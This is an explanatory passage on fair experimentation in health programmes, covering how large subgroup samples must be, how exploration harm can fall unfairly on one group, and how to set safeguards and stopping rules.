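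The trial therefore needs enough people from each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in response from 10% to 15% in one group, it would need about 680 people from that group under each policy. If the group makes up 5% of patients, a simple random sample of all patients would need about 27,000 people. Recruiting 1,360 people directly from the group would be much cheaper, and the analysis could reweight them when estimating the overall average.

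Trying out actions can also harm the people who receive the worse ones. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes research in which this harm fell unfairly on one group. The harm to that group could increase when the system also learned from a majority group, even though the system learned faster overall. The review calls these results preliminary because they apply only to linear models.

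A health programme can limit the risk by randomising only between actions that staff consider reasonable for the patient. It should also decide in advance how many adverse events in any one group would stop the trial. In a small group, a few chance events could be enough to stop it, but the programme would lose only some time and data.
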